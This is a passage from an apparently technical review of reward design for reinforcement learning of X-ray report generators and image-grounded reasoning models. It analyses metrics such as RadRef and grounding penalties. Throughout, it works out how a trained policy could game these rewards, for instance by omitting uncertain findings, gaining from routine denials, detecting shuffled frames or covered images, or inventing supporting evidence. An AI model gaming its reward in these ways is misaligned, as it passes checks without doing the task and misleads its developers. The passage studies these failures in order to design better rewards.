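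Giving metrics equal weights in a combined reward doesn't give them equal influence on training, because their influence also depends on how much each one varies. In the GRPO-only run on MIMIC-CXR, the generic reports still averaged 0.407 on RaTEScore, compared with 0.543 for the supervised model, and RaTEScore made up almost two thirds of their reward.

### Showing the policy a better draft

Changing the reward doesn't help if every draft in a group has the same fault. EditGRPO, by Zhang and colleagues, therefore adds corrected drafts. For each study, it samples five draft reports and makes an edited copy of each. A program compares the medical terms in the draft with those in the reference. It may replace a sentence that contradicts the reference, replace or delete one that contains a false finding, or append a sentence with a missing finding.

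Suppose a patient has a pleural effusion, but the model reports no effusion in all five drafts, and each draft earns a reward of 0.6. Because the rewards are equal, every draft has an advantage of zero, and GRPO gets no training signal. Adding five copies edited to include the effusion, each earning 0.9, raises the group average to 0.75. The original drafts then have an advantage of −0.15 and the edited ones +0.15, so training favours mentioning the effusion.

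Editing single sentences worked better than editing whole reports. When the researchers edited whole reports, training became unstable and most scores fell below those of the version without edits. Their explanation is that a draft with one changed sentence is closer to what the policy might write itself than a fully edited one.

On MIMIC-CXR, dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation raised micro-F1 by 0.069, and the edits added only another 0.012. The supervised stage mattered more than either, since GRPO without it ended at 0.138.

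Chen and colleagues also use the reference report in direct preference optimisation, which makes that report more likely relative to the failed drafts. Their method gives this training more weight when many drafts in a group receive no reward. This raised recall from 0.605 to 0.832 and precision from 0.204 to 0.237, so the policy wasn't just naming more findings. Replacing the preference optimisation with ordinary supervised training on the same 1,000 studies lowered F1 to 0.106.

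Both methods give the policy examples, taken from the reference, that it would seldom produce itself. They can teach it to mention an effusion it used to ignore, but they also pass on the reference's omissions and any statements that the film alone doesn't support.

### Improvement beyond the reward

Some of the improvement extends beyond the metric used in training. The clearest case is Gundersen and colleagues' GLEU run, whose reward only compared word sequences. Micro-F1 still rose from 0.490 to 0.560, macro-F1 from 0.305 to 0.351 and GREEN from 0.291 to 0.337. A policy that had only learned to write normal reports would not have gained on macro-F1. All three scores probably rose because the references describe the films, so matching their wording more closely requires getting more of the findings right.

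The RadCliQ run improved on the same measures, but its label scores are weaker evidence because RadCliQ includes a comparison of CheXbert labels. LLaVA-Rad, an earlier report-writing model, still had a higher macro-F1 (0.392) than RadVLM did after reinforcement learning.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the improvement carries over to other hospitals. They trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on IU-Xray and on PadChest-GR, a Spanish dataset. On PadChest-GR, the average over their evaluation metrics was 0.174 after supervised training, 0.193 after GRPO without the division, and 0.260 with edited drafts. On IU-Xray, the averages were 0.403, 0.416 and 0.435. The PadChest-GR result is more persuasive, because a policy can score well on IU-Xray with normal reports. The averages include the three metrics used in the reward, but the X-rays and reference reports came from hospitals not in the training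 data.

### Did radiologists check the improvement against the films?

The evidence for most of these results is automatic comparison with reference reports. Gundersen and colleagues compare their policies using metrics, as do Zhang and colleagues, who acknowledge that their metrics may not fully match radiologists' judgments, so human evaluation is still necessary.

Chen and colleagues come closest to checking their policy against the image. They tested it on 200 CheXpert studies that three radiologists had labelled independently, with the majority deciding each label. This avoids treating a finding's omission from a written report as proof that it is absent.

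| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OraPO | 0.234 | 0.641 | 0.288 |
| MambaXray-L | 0.395 | 0.326 | 0.280 |
| GPT-5 (Thinking) | 0.261 | 0.421 | 0.301 |

The policy still found many more of the abnormalities than the other two systems, so its high recall wasn't due only to how reports are written. Its precision remained low, and its F1 lead of 0.008 over MambaXray-L is too small to mean much with 200 studies.

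The table doesn't include the same model before reinforcement learning or after training with another reward, so it can't show how much of the result came from the reward. The radiologists labelled films but didn't read the drafts. A draft could get the label for a pleural effusion right and still put it on the wrong side, overstate its size or report a change since the last examination that hadn't happened.

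## Can a report be scored against the X-ray itself?

Comparing a generated report with a reference report can't detect a finding that both leave out, and reference reports leave out findings often enough to matter. Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, compared reports from the CheXpert dataset with radiologists' labels of the X-rays themselves. The reports didn't mention 16 of 142 pleural effusions (11%), 21 of 55 cases of atelectasis, in which part of a lung doesn't fully expand (38%), and 14 of 32 enlarged hearts (44%).

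Many of these omissions were probably deliberate. When an intensive-care doctor only wants to know whether a catheter is in the right place, a radiologist may not bother to mention a mildly enlarged heart. A policy trained to match these reports learns to leave out such findings too.

One remedy is to keep the reports and correct for their omissions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 films show a small effusion, but the reports mention only 60 of them. Ordinary training treats the other 940 films as examples where a draft should not mention an effusion, although 40 of them show one. Kobayashi and colleagues' method gives the 60 known cases the weight of 100 and reduces the weight of the evidence for leaving the effusion out from 940 films to 900. This requires an estimate of how common the finding is and assumes that radiologists omit it at random, which is doubtful if they omit faint effusions more often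 than obvious ones. The method therefore treats subtypes such as "small left-sided pleural effusion" separately. Models trained this way detected more of the unreported findings than those trained with standard methods.

The correction holds on average over many films, but a grader must see the individual film to tell whether its draft has missed something.

### From X-ray to score

RadRef, the metric of Schwartz and colleagues, takes its beliefs mainly from MedGemma-27B, which answers two opposed questions about each of the 69 findings. If p is the probability that it answers "yes" when asked whether a finding is present, and a the probability that it answers "yes" when asked whether the chest is free of it, the belief in the finding is

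I = (p + 1 − a)/2.

A model that answers "yes" to everything therefore produces a belief of 0.5, which expresses complete uncertainty, instead of a confident error.

RadVLM-7B, an earlier version of the model that Gundersen and colleagues trained, then writes five general descriptions of the X-ray. These descriptions can only raise a belief. For example, if four of the five mention an effusion, the belief in an effusion rises to 0.8 unless it was already higher.

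GPT-4o-mini sorts the draft's claims, counting "possible effusion" as an assertion and "lungs are clear" as a denial of every finding it rules out.

RadRef derives the score for each finding from the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts that squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome. It treats an assertion as a forecast of 1, a denial as 0 and silence as ½. For a belief I that the finding is present, the expected penalties are 1 − I for an assertion, I for a denial and ¼ for silence. Subtracting each penalty from the ¼ for silence gives scores of I − ¾ for an assertion, ¼ − I for a denial and 0 for silence. An assertion therefore scores above 0 only if I is above ¾, and a denial only if I is below ¼.

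Here is an invented draft that mentions an effusion, rules out a collapsed lung and misses a nodule.

| Finding | Belief | Draft | Score | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.95 | asserts it | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.05 | denies it | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Nodule | 0.85 | doesn't mention it | 0 | 0.10 |

RadRef divides the total by the best possible total for the film, so this draft scores 0.40/0.50, or 0.80. If the draft also asserted the nodule, it would score 1, and if it denied the nodule, it would score −0.40.

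This calculation leaves out the weights. RadRef gives more weight to findings with confident beliefs and to findings that matter for the clinical indication, the reason for ordering the X-ray. A language model sorts the findings into five levels of relevance, whose squared weights run from 1 to 0.01. Suppose the doctor was looking for an effusion, and the language model puts collapsed lung in the second level and classes the nodule as incidental, with a weight of 0.09. With all the weights included, the draft scores 0.66 without the nodule and 0.67 with it. The metric can detect an omission that the reference shares, but the score barely changes if the omitted finding is unrelated to the doctor's question.

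### Agreement with radiologists

RadRef's 73.1% agreement with radiologists on ReXVal excludes ties, and RadRef gave different scores to only 61.8% of pairs. Counting each tie as half a success lowers agreement to 64.3%. When two drafts tie, GRPO training does not favor either one.

Agreement also depends heavily on the model that answers the questions. It was 68.6% with Lingshu-32B in place of MedGemma-27B, and 43.3%, no better than guessing, with the much smaller MedGemma-4B. When a candidate report included a finding that the reference denied, MedGemma-4B's average belief in the finding was 0.75, compared with 0.30 for MedGemma-27B. A policy trained against MedGemma-4B would often be rewarded for false findings.

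Schwartz and colleagues also had two radiologists judge 200 reports against the X-rays. For each of 100 studies, the radiologists received the original report and one written by MAIRA-2 or LLaVA-Rad, in random order and without labels. RadRef's ranking of the two reports by omissions agreed moderately less with the radiologists' ranking (τ = 0.295, 95% interval 0.10 to 0.47) than the two radiologists agreed with each other (τ = 0.386, 0.20 to 0.55).

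The comparison slightly favors RadRef, because its target was the average of two readers' counts, which is less noisy than a single reader's count. Each pair also compared a human's report with a model's, and radiologists tend to report more findings. In a related test on 498 studies, RadRef ranked the radiologist's report above LLaVA-Rad's 64.1% of the time, while choosing the report with more asserted findings picked the radiologist's 62.2% of the time. RadRef's advantage over this rule was larger with MAIRA-2's reports (66.5% against 56.8%).

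When Schwartz and colleagues ranked only the 100 model-written reports across films, RadRef agreed with one reader on 64.1% of pairs for omissions but with the other on only 53.0%. For false findings, it agreed with them on 50.1% and 51.9% of pairs, about what guessing would give, while CRIMSON reached about 76% with both readers.

RadRef-FF, a separate count of assertions with a belief below ¼, did better on false findings when the two reports described the same film. Its τ with the radiologists was 0.29, compared with 0.15 for the number of assertions. Adding this count to the reward would probably discourage false findings better than relying on the main score.

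### Changing the film, the report and the indication

To test whether RadRef uses the film, Schwartz and colleagues scored the ReXVal reports against other patients' films. RadRef's agreement with radiologists was 4.1 standard deviations higher with the right films than its average over 20 random re-pairings. Reassigning the reports instead gave a difference of 3.6 standard deviations. A grader that ignored the film would show no difference in the first test, so RadRef does use it. But these results don't show how many percentage points of agreement depend on the film.

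Replacing the indication with another patient's made less difference. RadRef's preference for the radiologist's report over MAIRA-2's fell by 2.7 percentage points (95% interval −0.7 to 6.0), and its preference over LLaVA-Rad's fell by 1.7 (−1.7 to 5.0). The indication changes individual scores, but these results don't establish that the correct indication improves the rankings.

An empty report always scores 0 on RadRef, and it outscored MAIRA-2's report on 30.7% of the 150 studies that Schwartz and colleagues used to run the same test on other metrics. In a larger set of 500 studies, 23.4% of the radiologists' own reports scored below 0, so on those studies a policy would get a higher reward for writing nothing than for writing the radiologist's report. No one checked whether the reports or the beliefs were wrong.

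It would also be useful to test the model on a blank film. If it still assigns a high probability to a finding, that probability reflects its prior for a typical patient.

### Checking each claim and its location

Some other graders check what a draft states but don't look for omissions. Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues trained one such grader in *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports* (2025). The network takes an X-ray and a finding, judges whether the finding is real, and draws a box around it. They made false examples by reversing, moving or replacing real findings, which gave about 27 million in all. The network was 90 to 94% accurate on four datasets.

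Those accuracies are less impressive than they look because most of the examples are false. If the test portions have the same mix as the full datasets, always answering "false" would be 73 to 92% accurate. On MS-CXR, the network reached 94%, while always answering "false" would reach about 92%. A text-only model might do better than that constant answer, because a random replacement can be a rare finding that any given patient is unlikely to have.

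Mahmood and colleagues also report a concordance of 0.997 between the network's error scores for generated reports and scores based on the correct findings and locations. Concordance measures how closely two sets of numbers match, with 1 for a perfect match. The paper gives average scores for seven report generators on four datasets, and those 28 pairs of averages are enough to reproduce the 0.997. The result therefore shows that the network can estimate a generator's average error rate, but not that it can rank several drafts of a report on the same X-ray.

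In *Anatomically-Grounded Fact Checking of Automated Chest X-ray Reports* (2024), Mahmood, Reyes and colleagues from the same group used an earlier checker to correct finished reports, improving report quality by over 40%. Using a checker this way avoids the risk that a policy learns to exploit it. The group leaves handling omissions and using a checker in training to future work.

RadFact can also check locations, but it still doesn't use the X-ray. Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024) designed it in *MAIRA-2* for reports in which each finding comes with one or more boxes. A sentence passes the spatial check if the reference report supports its text and at least half of its boxed area lies inside the matching reference boxes. On one test set, 69% of MAIRA-2's boxed sentences with supported text also had correct boxes, but only 33.5% of all its boxed sentences passed both checks.

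Even accurate boxes don't show that the model used those parts of the film when it wrote the report, because a separate model can add the boxes afterwards. Zhang, Chandra and Nicolson (2025) built such a model in *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding*, and it can add boxes to any generator's finished report.

### Rewards that ask for visual evidence

Gundersen and colleagues trained report writing and box drawing in separate runs, so neither reward required a sentence in a report to match a place on the X-ray. Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra combined the two in *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Before writing its report, their model lists parts of the chest, such as the left lung, with a box and a description for each. One reward measures how well the boxes overlap those in a dataset, and the other compares the descriptions using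 RadGraph-F1.

Each reward failed when they used it alone. With only the box reward, the policy drew good boxes but repeated the same findings. With only the description reward, it attached correct findings to the wrong parts of the chest and scored lower than it would have with no reward. They therefore gave credit for a description only if its box overlapped the correct one by more than 25%.

The combined reward is still image-blind, because its boxes and descriptions come from Chest ImaGenome, a dataset that links phrases in existing reports to parts of the chest. A finding that the radiologist left out of the report is therefore missing from the reward's reference data too. The box reward may also be easy to earn without examining the X-ray closely, because hearts and lungs are in roughly the same place on most frontal X-rays. Scoring the same average boxes for every X-ray would show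 how much of the reward a policy can earn this way.

*UR2-MLLM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the X-ray in the reward. When its 3-billion-parameter policy expresses doubt about a region, it can draw a box around the region and write a sentence about it. BiomedCLIP, a model that compares images with text, scores how well the sentence matches the part of the X-ray inside the box. The reward is this score minus the average score for random boxes of the same size.

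Subtracting the scores for random boxes removes the score that any sentence about chest X-rays would get on any part of one. The difference may still depend more on the sentence's topic than on its truth, since "the heart is enlarged" and "the heart is normal" both match a picture of a heart better than one of a shoulder. In an example that *UR2-MLLM* presents as a success, the policy draws a box around the left lung and describes a possible tumour there, although neither the reference nor the policy's final report mentions one.

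Adding this reward raised the reports' macro-F1 on the CheXbert labels from 13.0% to 14.0% and recall from 30.6% to 32.4%, but precision fell from 26.1% to 18.0%. No radiologist assessed the reports.

The full reinforcement learning stage, which also used other rewards, did improve the policy's choice of when to look again. Before this stage, the policy re-examined 25.5% of films, including 25.6% of those that needed it, which is no better than chance. Afterwards it re-examined 51.6%, including 64.3% of those that needed it. The policy may re-examine more films partly because a draft written without re-examining the film gets nothing from the similarity term.

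### What would a policy learn from RadRef?

The table separates the graders that researchers have used in training from those they have only tested on finished reports.

| Grader | Does its score use the film? | Can it detect an omission that the reference shares? | Did its developers train a policy on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadRef | yes | yes, for 69 findings | no |
| Fact-checking network | yes | no | no |
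| RadFact with boxes | no | no | no |
| Boxes and descriptions by region | no | no | yes |
| Similarity between region and sentence | yes | no | yes |

RadRef's behaviour as a reward is therefore a matter of prediction, but its formula allows some fairly specific predictions.

A policy would have little reason to mention uncertain findings. If the average belief in a nodule is 0.6 for films like the current one, asserting the nodule loses 0.15 points on average, while leaving it out loses none. RadRef's threshold of 0.75 is stricter than GREEN's, which never exceeds 0.5. Writing "possible nodule" wouldn't help, because RadRef scores it as a plain assertion. The policy would learn to leave out the hedged findings that a doctor might want to follow up.

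It would also gain a lot from routine denials. Suppose 30 findings have a belief of 0.05 and two have a belief of 0.9, and ignore the weights. Denying the 30 absent findings earns 6.0 points, and asserting the other two adds only 0.3. A normal report, which denies all 32, still earns 4.7 points, or 75% of the maximum. A policy could raise this to 95% by learning not to mention the two abnormalities at all.

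An example in Schwartz and colleagues' paper, which does use the weights, has the same imbalance. Both reports earned 0.08 for correctly denying a collapsed lung, while the radiologist's report earned only 0.01 for asserting an effusion with a belief of 0.80. Schwartz and colleagues tested an empty report but not a normal one, and the normal report is the more important test for training.

Errors in the beliefs would become errors in the policy. Suppose MedGemma mistakes a fold of skin for the edge of a collapsed lung and assigns a belief of 0.95 to a collapsed lung. A draft that asserts the collapse gains 0.20 points, and a draft that correctly denies it loses 0.70. Random errors of this kind would largely average out over a training run, but a model probably makes the same mistake on many similar films, and the policy can learn to repeat it. Measured against radiologists' reports, MedGemma-27B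 had a confident false-negative rate of 17.5% and a confident false-positive rate of 12.5%.

RadRef ignores findings outside its vocabulary, so correctly reporting or inventing one would not change the reward. It also ignores side, severity and change over time, so "large right pleural effusion", "small left pleural effusion" and "pleural effusion" all get the same score. Only the KL penalty or another reward would discourage the policy from dropping these details or getting them wrong.

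A longer vocabulary would help only if the model could answer questions about the added terms. When Schwartz and colleagues replaced their list with 62 terms from SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, agreement on omissions fell from 70.2% to 55.7%.

The policy and the grader may also make the same mistakes. If a developer trains a version of MedGemma against beliefs from MedGemma-27B, both models may miss the same faint nodules, and a draft that leaves out such a nodule would not lose any reward. Training RadVLM against RadRef would create a similar problem, because an earlier RadVLM writes the five descriptions. If all five mention an opacity that isn't there, the belief in it rises to 1 whatever MedGemma answers. The policy probably tends to make the same mistake, and it would get the maximum reward for repeating it.

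Scoring the trained policy's drafts with beliefs from an unrelated model could reveal some of these shared errors. MedGemma-27B and Lingshu-32B seem different enough to be useful for this, since the share of reports scoring below 0 differed by 15.4 percentage points between them. But if both models miss the same nodule, only a person who reads the X-ray would notice.

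## Which grounding checks still work when they are part of the reward?

RadRef's developers tested it only on finished reports, but several groups have made simpler grounding checks part of the reward, mostly for mathematics problems, everyday photographs and video. A check that works well as a test can fail as part of the reward, because training reinforces whatever raises the check's score.

A check constrains training if it meets two conditions. First, a policy must need to use what the image shows to raise its score on the check, so one that doesn't use the image must score well below one that does. Second, training with the check must improve a measure outside the reward, compared with the same training without the check. Looking for the simplest policy that would satisfy the check helps in examining the first condition.

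*Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) repeats an observation from earlier work that a model can depend strongly on an image without using it correctly.

### Penalties for answers that survive a shuffle

Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B to answer questions about videos. The policy answered each question twice, once with the frames in order and once with the frames shuffled. The reward was

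0.9a + 0.1f − λh,

where a is 1 for a correct answer, f is 1 for the right format, and h is 1 if the answer is correct and stays the same after shuffling. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

To follow the effect, Xu measured the share of answers that shuffling left unchanged on 640 separate five-option questions about the order or progression of events. Without the penalty, this share stayed between 0.75 and 0.78 until about step 16, then rose abruptly, mostly between steps 16 and 24, and levelled off at 0.91. A second run with a different random seed gave almost the same curve.

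Before the jump, about three quarters of the model's answers already stayed the same when the frames were shuffled, though Xu describes it as genuinely sensitive to the shuffle. Either the starting model wasn't using frame order, or many of the questions don't need it. For example, if the question is what a boy did after falling over, and the clip shows only one of the five actions offered, a careful viewer gives the same answer whatever the frame order. Part of the jump could also come from the policy becoming more decisive, as with the medical models that changed their answers less after training.

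Stronger penalties lowered invariance, but they lowered accuracy too. Xu's averages are enough to split the answers into four groups:

| | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy with frames in order | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Correct, and the same after shuffling | 78% | 47% | 38% |
| Correct, but different after shuffling | 4% | 14% | 17% |
| Wrong, and the same after shuffling | 13% | 20% | 10% |
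| Wrong, but different after shuffling | 5% | 19% | 35% |

Xu interprets the lost accuracy as inflation from the shortcut, but the four groups suggest a less favourable interpretation. Between λ = 0 and λ = 2, the share of answers that change with frame order grew by 43 points. Only 13 of those points are correct answers, which the penalty was meant to encourage, and the other 30 are wrong answers.

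The reward may explain this. A correctly formatted answer earns 1 if it is right and changes after shuffling, and 0.1 if it is wrong. A right answer that stays the same after shuffling earns 1 − λ, which is 0 at λ = 1 and −1 at λ = 2. On a question that can be answered from one frame, a policy that reads the video perfectly would therefore earn more at either setting by answering wrongly. Right answers would always earn more than wrong ones if λ were below 0.9, but Xu tested only 0, 1 and 2.

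A policy could also avoid the penalty without following the events. It could answer intact clips from the wording of the question and switch to another option when it detects the jumps that shuffling creates. If its guesses on the intact clips were right, it would earn the full reward with zero invariance. Xu's diagnostic would not detect this policy because the diagnostic uses the same shuffle as the penalty. A different change, such as playing the clip backwards, would be a better test.

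Xu also tested when to add the penalty by training checkpoints of the unpenalised run for 50 more steps with λ = 1. Invariance fell to 0.60 when the penalty was added at the checkpoint before the jump, and to roughly 0.74 to 0.78 when it was added at the one during the jump. It stayed between 0.78 and 0.88 when the penalty was added at the checkpoint after the jump. Xu concludes that the penalty works best if it starts early.

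Another of Xu's runs complicates that advice. It had the same penalty from the start, yet its invariance rose to about 0.89 before falling to 0.67 later in its 150 steps. So an early penalty doesn't always prevent the jump, and a policy can reverse it with enough training. The late intervention may have been too short. Each timing result comes from a single run.

Rewarding a model for changing its answer when the input changes is safer when developers know the correct answer for the changed input. CORAL, the medical model that Zafar and colleagues trained, earned its extra reward on lookalike images with a different correct answer, so switching answers was correct.

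### Rewards for a different output when the image is covered

Another approach rewards the policy for producing different output when it loses the image. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, add the term

γ · KL(π(y | q, v) ‖ π(y | q, v_covered))

to the GRPO objective. Here v_covered is the same image with, for example, 60% of its squares covered at random, and γ is a small weight such as 0.01. Unlike the usual KL penalty, which holds the policy near its starting point, this term grows as the two distributions move apart, and training tries to increase it.

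Adding the new term to ordinary GRPO raised average accuracy over nine test sets from 47.9% to 49.9% for a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 58.8% to 61.7% for a 7-billion-parameter one. About 60% of the larger model's gain came from counting objects in computer-generated scenes, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. The researchers also sorted errors by hand. They attributed 67% of the errors they examined after ordinary GRPO to misreading the image, and the new term reduced such errors by 30.5%. These measures are independent of the reward, but the researchers who sorted the errors also designed the method.

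The term can still reward a policy that learns nothing about the patient. Suppose a policy answers "yes" to a question about an effusion with probability 0.8 on the intact film and 0.5 on the covered one. The divergence is 0.19 (natural log). A second policy answers "yes" with probability 0.99 on every intact film, with or without an effusion, and 0.01 on every covered film. Its divergence is 4.5, more than 20 times as large, even though the policy only has to detect whether the film is covered.

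Scoring answers against the key discourages this second policy, so a small γ can keep it in check on short answers. In long reasoning, a policy can raise the term through many more words, most of which have little effect on the final answer. Wang and colleagues saw training collapse in this way. With γ at 0.02 and no further safeguard, the 7-billion-parameter model began to write words unrelated to the problem. With γ at 0.04, the smaller model's average accuracy fell to 34.4%. Covering the whole image made the collapse happen sooner, and Wang and colleagues warn that a fully black image encourages the model to attend to the image regardless of what it shows.

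The proposed remedy is to penalise entropy, a measure of how uncertain the policy is about its next word, on both the intact and the covered image. This prevented the collapse at 0.02 but not at 0.04. It also creates a questionable incentive, because the model should often be uncertain when most of the film is covered, but the two terms together favour a confident answer that differs from the one on the intact film.

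The method may also need careful tuning for each new model. *Evidence-RL* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reran this one on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. The policy fell into repetitive loops, and 58% of its answers hit the 24,000-token limit. Average accuracy was 41.1%, compared with 61.2% for training on correct answers alone.

### Sensitive to covering, steady under noise

*Thinking with Deltas* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the term for covered images and adds an opposite one for noisy images. The policy is rewarded when its output changes because parts of the image are covered, and penalised when its output changes because of mild noise. This rules out a policy that reacts to any disturbance, but not one that recognises covered squares and changes its output only when it sees them.

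Both terms improved the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model. Its average across ten mathematics and medical test sets was 65.4% with GRPO alone, 68.1% with the covering term, 67.0% with the noise term and 69.7% with both. On the four medical sets, the average rose from 70.4% to 76.4%.

It is less clear that the medical gain came from reading the evidence. Covering 20% of the squares worked better on medical images than covering 60% (74.3% against 71.4%). Gao and colleagues attribute this to heavy covering destroying small lesions. But if a lesion fits inside one square, covering a random 20% of the squares will miss it four times out of five. The correct answer then stays the same, but the term still rewards the model for giving a different output.

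The paper is better known for a blind test that removed images only at evaluation, not during training. On six mathematics and science sets, a GRPO-trained policy averaged 62.0% with the images and 58.3% without them, while a DAPO-trained policy averaged 55.8% with them and 56.3% without. On MathVista, a set of illustrated mathematics problems, replacing the images with blank ones raised the DAPO policy's accuracy from 61.9% to 65.4%. Gao and colleagues conclude that such training produces "blind reasoners".

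The test shows that these policies can answer most of the questions they get right even when the images are removed. It doesn't show that training reduced their dependence on images, because that would require the untrained model's score without images. Gao and colleagues also don't report a blind test of the policies trained with their own method, which would have been the most direct independent check.

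Wang and colleagues list a vision-centred version of MathVerse, another mathematics benchmark, among the tests that require reading the image, and their method gained 3.3 points on it. But in the later study's blind test, the GRPO policy scored 61.7% on this version with the images and 61.1% without them, so improvement on it could come from better reasoning about the text.

### Rewards for information from the image

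A reward based on entropy avoids the runaway growth of the KL term, at least for a simple decision. *Supplementary Materials for "VES-RFT"* describes one that starts from the difference

H(Z | q) − H(Z | q, v),

where Z is a decision, such as whether a picture contains a dog, and H is the policy's uncertainty about it. If the policy gives "yes" a probability of 50% without the picture and 95% with it, its uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.29, a difference of 0.71. For a yes/no decision, the difference can never exceed 1 bit.

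The easiest way to increase the difference in certainty with and without the picture is to become less certain without it. A policy that is 80% certain of its answer without the picture and 95% certain with it has a difference of 0.44 bits. If its certainty without the picture falls to 50%, the difference rises to 0.71 bits, although its perception is unchanged. This drop in certainty is harmless and may even be desirable. The difference is also the same whether the 95% answer is right or wrong, so the method combines it with a score for correctness.

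On POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in a photograph, accuracy rose after training from 82.0% to 87.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 84.8% to 88.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Half of the questions name an absent object, so a policy that always gave the same answer would score 50%. The gains probably reflect better use of the pictures, but the only comparison is with the models before training, so the effect of the entropy reward can't be separated from that of the correctness score. Training and evaluation also used the same program to check answers.

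*MIRL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar difference to each word of a description and averages the results. The policy writes ten descriptions of an image, and training continues the reasoning from the six with the highest scores. All ten also receive their scores as rewards. On MathVista questions that the model could not answer without the image, accuracy was about 32% for the lowest-scoring group of descriptions and 80% for the highest.

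That contrast pools different questions, and an easy diagram may lead to both a confident description and a correct answer. As with the report metrics, training needs to distinguish between several outputs for the same image. In a fairer comparison, average accuracy on mathematics is 73.4% when the six best-scoring descriptions are chosen and 72.6% when six are chosen at random, so the score seems to help only slightly.

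A policy could raise the score by describing details that are hard to guess but irrelevant, such as the position of a side marker on an X-ray. Checking answers against the answer key limits this only if the irrelevant details make the answers worse. Zhang and colleagues report that the reward mainly stabilises training and helps the model learn the format faster, and doesn't raise accuracy much by itself.

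### Descriptions that must suffice without the image

The reward can also depend on whether a description is enough to answer the question without the image. In Vision-SR1, the policy describes the image, then answers the question from that description alone, and earns a reward if the answer matches the key.

The reader cannot see the image, but the reward can still constrain what the policy perceives because the correct answer varies with the image. *Evidence-RL* proves that a reward provides no information about the visual evidence if, for a given question and answer, it does not depend on the image. A reward based on an answer key does depend on the image, since the answer "left" to "Which side is the effusion on?" earns a point only on some films. As with any answer key, the constraint is weak if the answer can be guessed from the wording of the question.

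An invented description passes whenever it leads to the right answer. Suppose a film shows only a left effusion, and the policy outputs, "There is fluid at the left base, a pacemaker and an old rib fracture." The reader correctly answers "left", and the description receives the full reward even though the pacemaker and fracture are invented. A policy can also produce an answer first and then generate false evidence for it, as with the invented chart values.

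The policy would find it harder to tailor the description to the answer if it had to write the description before receiving the question. Using several questions would test more of the description. With ten independent yes/no questions and even odds on each, guessing gets all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts. Rewards based on the 14 report labels work in a similar way. Neither method penalizes false statements about things its questions or labels don't cover.

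Results for the description reward are mixed so far. *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compares Vision-SR1 with GRPO on six mathematics and logic benchmarks. With 3-billion-parameter models, Vision-SR1 averaged 37.2% and GRPO 34.8%, while Visionary-R1, which also rewards a caption written before the reasoning, averaged 33.6%. With 7-billion-parameter models, Vision-SR1 averaged 42.1% and GRPO 44.2%. The models were trained with different recipes, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the description reward.

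### Checklists that act as a gate

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues propose PEARL, which tests the policy on simple visual questions before the main problem. GPT-4.1 writes the questions and answers in advance. For a geometry problem, a question might be which angle has a certain label or how many triangles the diagram contains.

The policy answers the whole checklist five times. Let P be the share of correct answers over all five attempts. If P is zero, training skips the main problem. Otherwise, training multiplies the advantages of the answers to the main problem by the smaller of P and 0.5. The checklist answers also provide a separate reward with a weight of 0.1.

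This gate is very easy to pass, although a gate seems stricter than a bonus because a policy can't make up for failing the checklist by getting the main answer right. If the checklist has four questions with four options each, a policy that guesses at random will almost always get at least one of its 20 answers right. Its average P is 0.25, so it still learns from the main problem at half the maximum rate.

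Another weakness is that every answer to the main problem gets the same multiplier, so a correct solution that uses the diagram and a correct guess still have equal advantages. The gate influences which problems the policy learns from but not which solutions it learns to prefer. A policy could read the diagram to pass the checklist and then ignore it when solving the main problem.

The experiments also suggest that the separate reward matters more than the gate. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 44.2% with GRPO and 45.8% with the checklist reward. Changing how problems were filtered and removing the KL penalty raised the average to 46.7%, and adding the gate and multiplier raised it to 47.9%. When the researchers set the weight of the checklist reward to zero, the average was only 44.8%.

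That reward is easier to justify than the gate because it amounts to adding visual questions with known answers to the training data. Those questions require the policy to use the image only if it can't answer them from the problem's text. The instructions to GPT-4.1 allow facts that appear in either the image or the text, so some questions may be answerable without the image.

The independent evidence for PEARL is better than for most of these methods. On a version of MathVerse that puts the problem text inside the picture, accuracy was 50.8% with PEARL and 46.4% with GRPO. In an analysis of errors on another mathematics benchmark, GRPO reduced reasoning errors but left perception errors almost unchanged, while PEARL reduced both. PEARL also outperformed GRPO on a 32-billion-parameter model (56.0% against 54.6%). For the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, GRPO lowered the average from 62.0% to 61.1%, while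 PEARL raised it to 63.5%. But Zhang and colleagues did not swap the images, so the results don't show whether individual solutions depend on the image.

A longer checklist is not necessarily better. The average was 45.5% when GPT-4.1's questions came from a detailed description of the whole image and 47.9% when they came from the main problem, perhaps because the latter covered the details that the problem needed.

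### Removing the evidence for an answer

Some methods guide the model's attention to connect its answer with a particular part of the image. *Attend to Evidence* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains the policy to attend to regions that people have marked as relevant, but only when the answer earns a high reward. This raised average scores by 2.5 to 3.1 points over DAPO. However, attention to a region is, on its own, weak evidence that the model used it.

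*Evidence-RL* removes the region instead. For an answer y and a region Ω, it computes

s(Ω) = log π(y | v, q) − log π(y | v without Ω, q),

which is how much support the answer loses when the region disappears. It removes a region by replacing its visual tokens with the average of neighbouring ones. It then compares the loss for the proposed evidence region with the losses for three other regions of the same size:

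m = tanh((s(evidence) − mean of the other three) / (their standard deviation + ε)),

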